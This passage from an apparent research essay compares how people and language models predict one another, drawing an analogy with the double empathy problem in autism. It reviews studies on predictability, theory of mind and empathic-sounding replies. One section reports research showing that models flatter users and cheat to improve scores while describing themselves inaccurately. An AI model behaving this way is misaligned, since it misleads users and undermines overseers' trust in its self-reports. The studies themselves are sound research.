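| **Small changes of quantity ("all birds" to "some birds")** | 82% | 84% |
| **Changes to an underlying assumption** | 36% | 40% |

Confidence rose a great deal, while accuracy rose by 14 correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. In a few cases, a persuasive detail in the explanation led someone to abandon a correct prediction. The questions in the last row asked, for instance, what would happen if France had a president and no king. People did worse than a coin toss on these questions, because they tended to expect the opposite of what GPT-4 did.

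### A different mechanism can still be predictable

People can also predict some things that work differently from them. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 hidden algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

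The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm ranked posts by a single concept, people were familiar with that concept, and the algorithm applied it much as they would. One algorithm that met all three conditions used GPT-4o to rate how well each post was written. People were right 85% of the time about algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time about the rest. An algorithm that ranked posts by the share of odd digits in their numbers of likes, views and so on failed at least one condition, although it is far simpler than GPT-4o.

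This is good evidence against the simplest version of the mismatch argument. A person can predict a language model's judgment of a piece of writing even when the model reaches it in a completely different way from a person. Similarity does matter in the third condition, but it is between the judgments, regardless of what produces them.

Prediction was easier in the experiment than it is in ordinary use, because each algorithm did only one job. A chatbot may give medical advice, write poems and correct spreadsheets. The experiment's design also partly guaranteed that the third condition would hold, since some of the algorithms that failed it contained random noise, which nobody could have predicted even with a similar mind.

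### How well AI models predict people

Models do well on written tests of social understanding. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were better than people at identifying misunderstandings, white lies and double bluffs in short scenarios. These models are old, so the result underestimates what current ones can do. But scores on such tests were poor predictors of how Morrison's participants got on in real conversations, and they may be poor predictors for models too.

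Predicting what real people will do is harder. Peterson, Sucholutsky, Griffiths and others compared language models' simulated choices and predictions with a large set of human decisions. Neither matched what people had chosen, even though the models can seem to behave as we would expect a person to.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 could predict whether learners would get each step of a problem right. Its estimated probabilities were too high by 0.325 on average, so if learners succeeded half the time, it would predict about 83%. With more context about the problem and the learner's work, the overestimate rose to 0.468. The model also barely distinguished the steps that learners got right from those they got wrong, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.10 in the two conditions.

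One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1's estimates reflected how easy the steps were for the model itself. That would be an example of the first premise, assuming that others are like oneself. Human experts who have forgotten what it is like to be a beginner may make the same mistake. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether a model overestimates learners most on the problems it solves most easily.

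A language model has plenty of material for judging what people are like on average. The learner study suggests that, at least for GPT-4.1, such judgments are a poor substitute for knowing the individual.

### Familiar language and mistaken confidence

AI models also differ from unfamiliar humans in ways that make the analogy with neurotypes misleading. Strangers often form a worse impression of an autistic person than of a non-autistic person within seconds, so the difference affects how they feel about the person even when they understand what the person means well enough. A language model, however, is trained on human writing and can sound like an attentive friend whatever is going on inside it.

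Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) note in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that people often judge a language model's replies more empathic than human ones when they don't know who wrote them. In their experiment, 968 people tried to comfort a language model playing someone with troubles. The participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it, and personalised feedback from a model improved what they wrote. The skill of sounding caring is evidently separable from the feeling, and a model may have that skill without feeling anything.

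Between autistic and non-autistic people, the better-supported problem is lower comfort with little loss of accuracy. With AI models, the danger is the reverse, that people feel understood and are confident they understand the model but predict it badly. The explanations in Hong and Roth's study had roughly this effect on confidence. But the evidence for comfort and the evidence for poor prediction come from different experiments, so it is still an inference that the two occur together. Researchers could test this by having people talk to a chatbot for a week, rate how well they get on with it, and then predict its answers to new questions.

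Labelling an AI also seems to have a different effect from disclosing an autism diagnosis. People tend to like an autistic stranger more when they know the diagnosis, whereas Kumar and colleagues report that people who receive a supportive message feel less heard when told an AI wrote it. Telling users they are talking to an AI may therefore reduce misplaced closeness, but it doesn't tell them what the AI will do next.

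### Asking the model about itself

Asking people what they are like is an imperfect way to find out, and it hardly works at all with current language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour, on habits such as flattering the user and cheating to get a better score. The average correlation was only 0.04. Giving a model examples of its own past behaviour raised it to 0.19, while an analyst with the same record reached 0.28.

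The average behaviour of other models did best, at 0.53. What other models do is a better guide to whether a model will flatter you than what the model says when asked. This is the same kind of information as the group average in the preference study, and it works well because models behave so much alike.

The finding also affects how to run a double empathy experiment with AI. Studies of empathic accuracy score readers against the target's own report. If the target were a model, this would reward readers who guessed the model's description of itself, even if it then behaved differently. Researchers need to score readers against the model's behavior instead.

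Models are easier to study than people in one way. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one word at a time, which no human participant would tolerate. But companies keep replacing their models, so what users learn about one may not hold for its successor.

### Who knows more about whom?

Milton thought that autistic people know the majority better than the majority knows them, and the imbalance between people and AI is much greater. Language models learn from more writing by and about people than anyone could read in a lifetime, while most users know very little about how a model works. On this reasoning, models should eventually read people better than people read them, and the misreading would become one-sided instead of mutual, as the argument concludes it is.

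The results so far don't show such a clear advantage. GPT-4.1 was trained on all that writing and still misjudged learners. What people have written about a group can also be wrong. If much of the writing about autism comes from non-autistic people who see it as a deficit, that could explain the judgments of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though neither study traced those judgments to the training text. Autistic people who use a model as an interpreter may then get the majority's view of them in a friendlier tone.

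We also don't know whether similarity helps models read each other. A fair test would use the four-way design from the human studies, with people and models each predicting both people and models on the same questions. Hong and Roth's study covers part of this design, because language models also predicted other models' answers. Explanations improved a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker model's by about 30, compared with 2 points for people. This looks like a match effect, in which one model's explanations are more useful to another model than to a person, but much of the improvement may come from the models guessing more often once they had an explanation. They could apparently decline to guess when they lacked information, whereas people had to answer every time.
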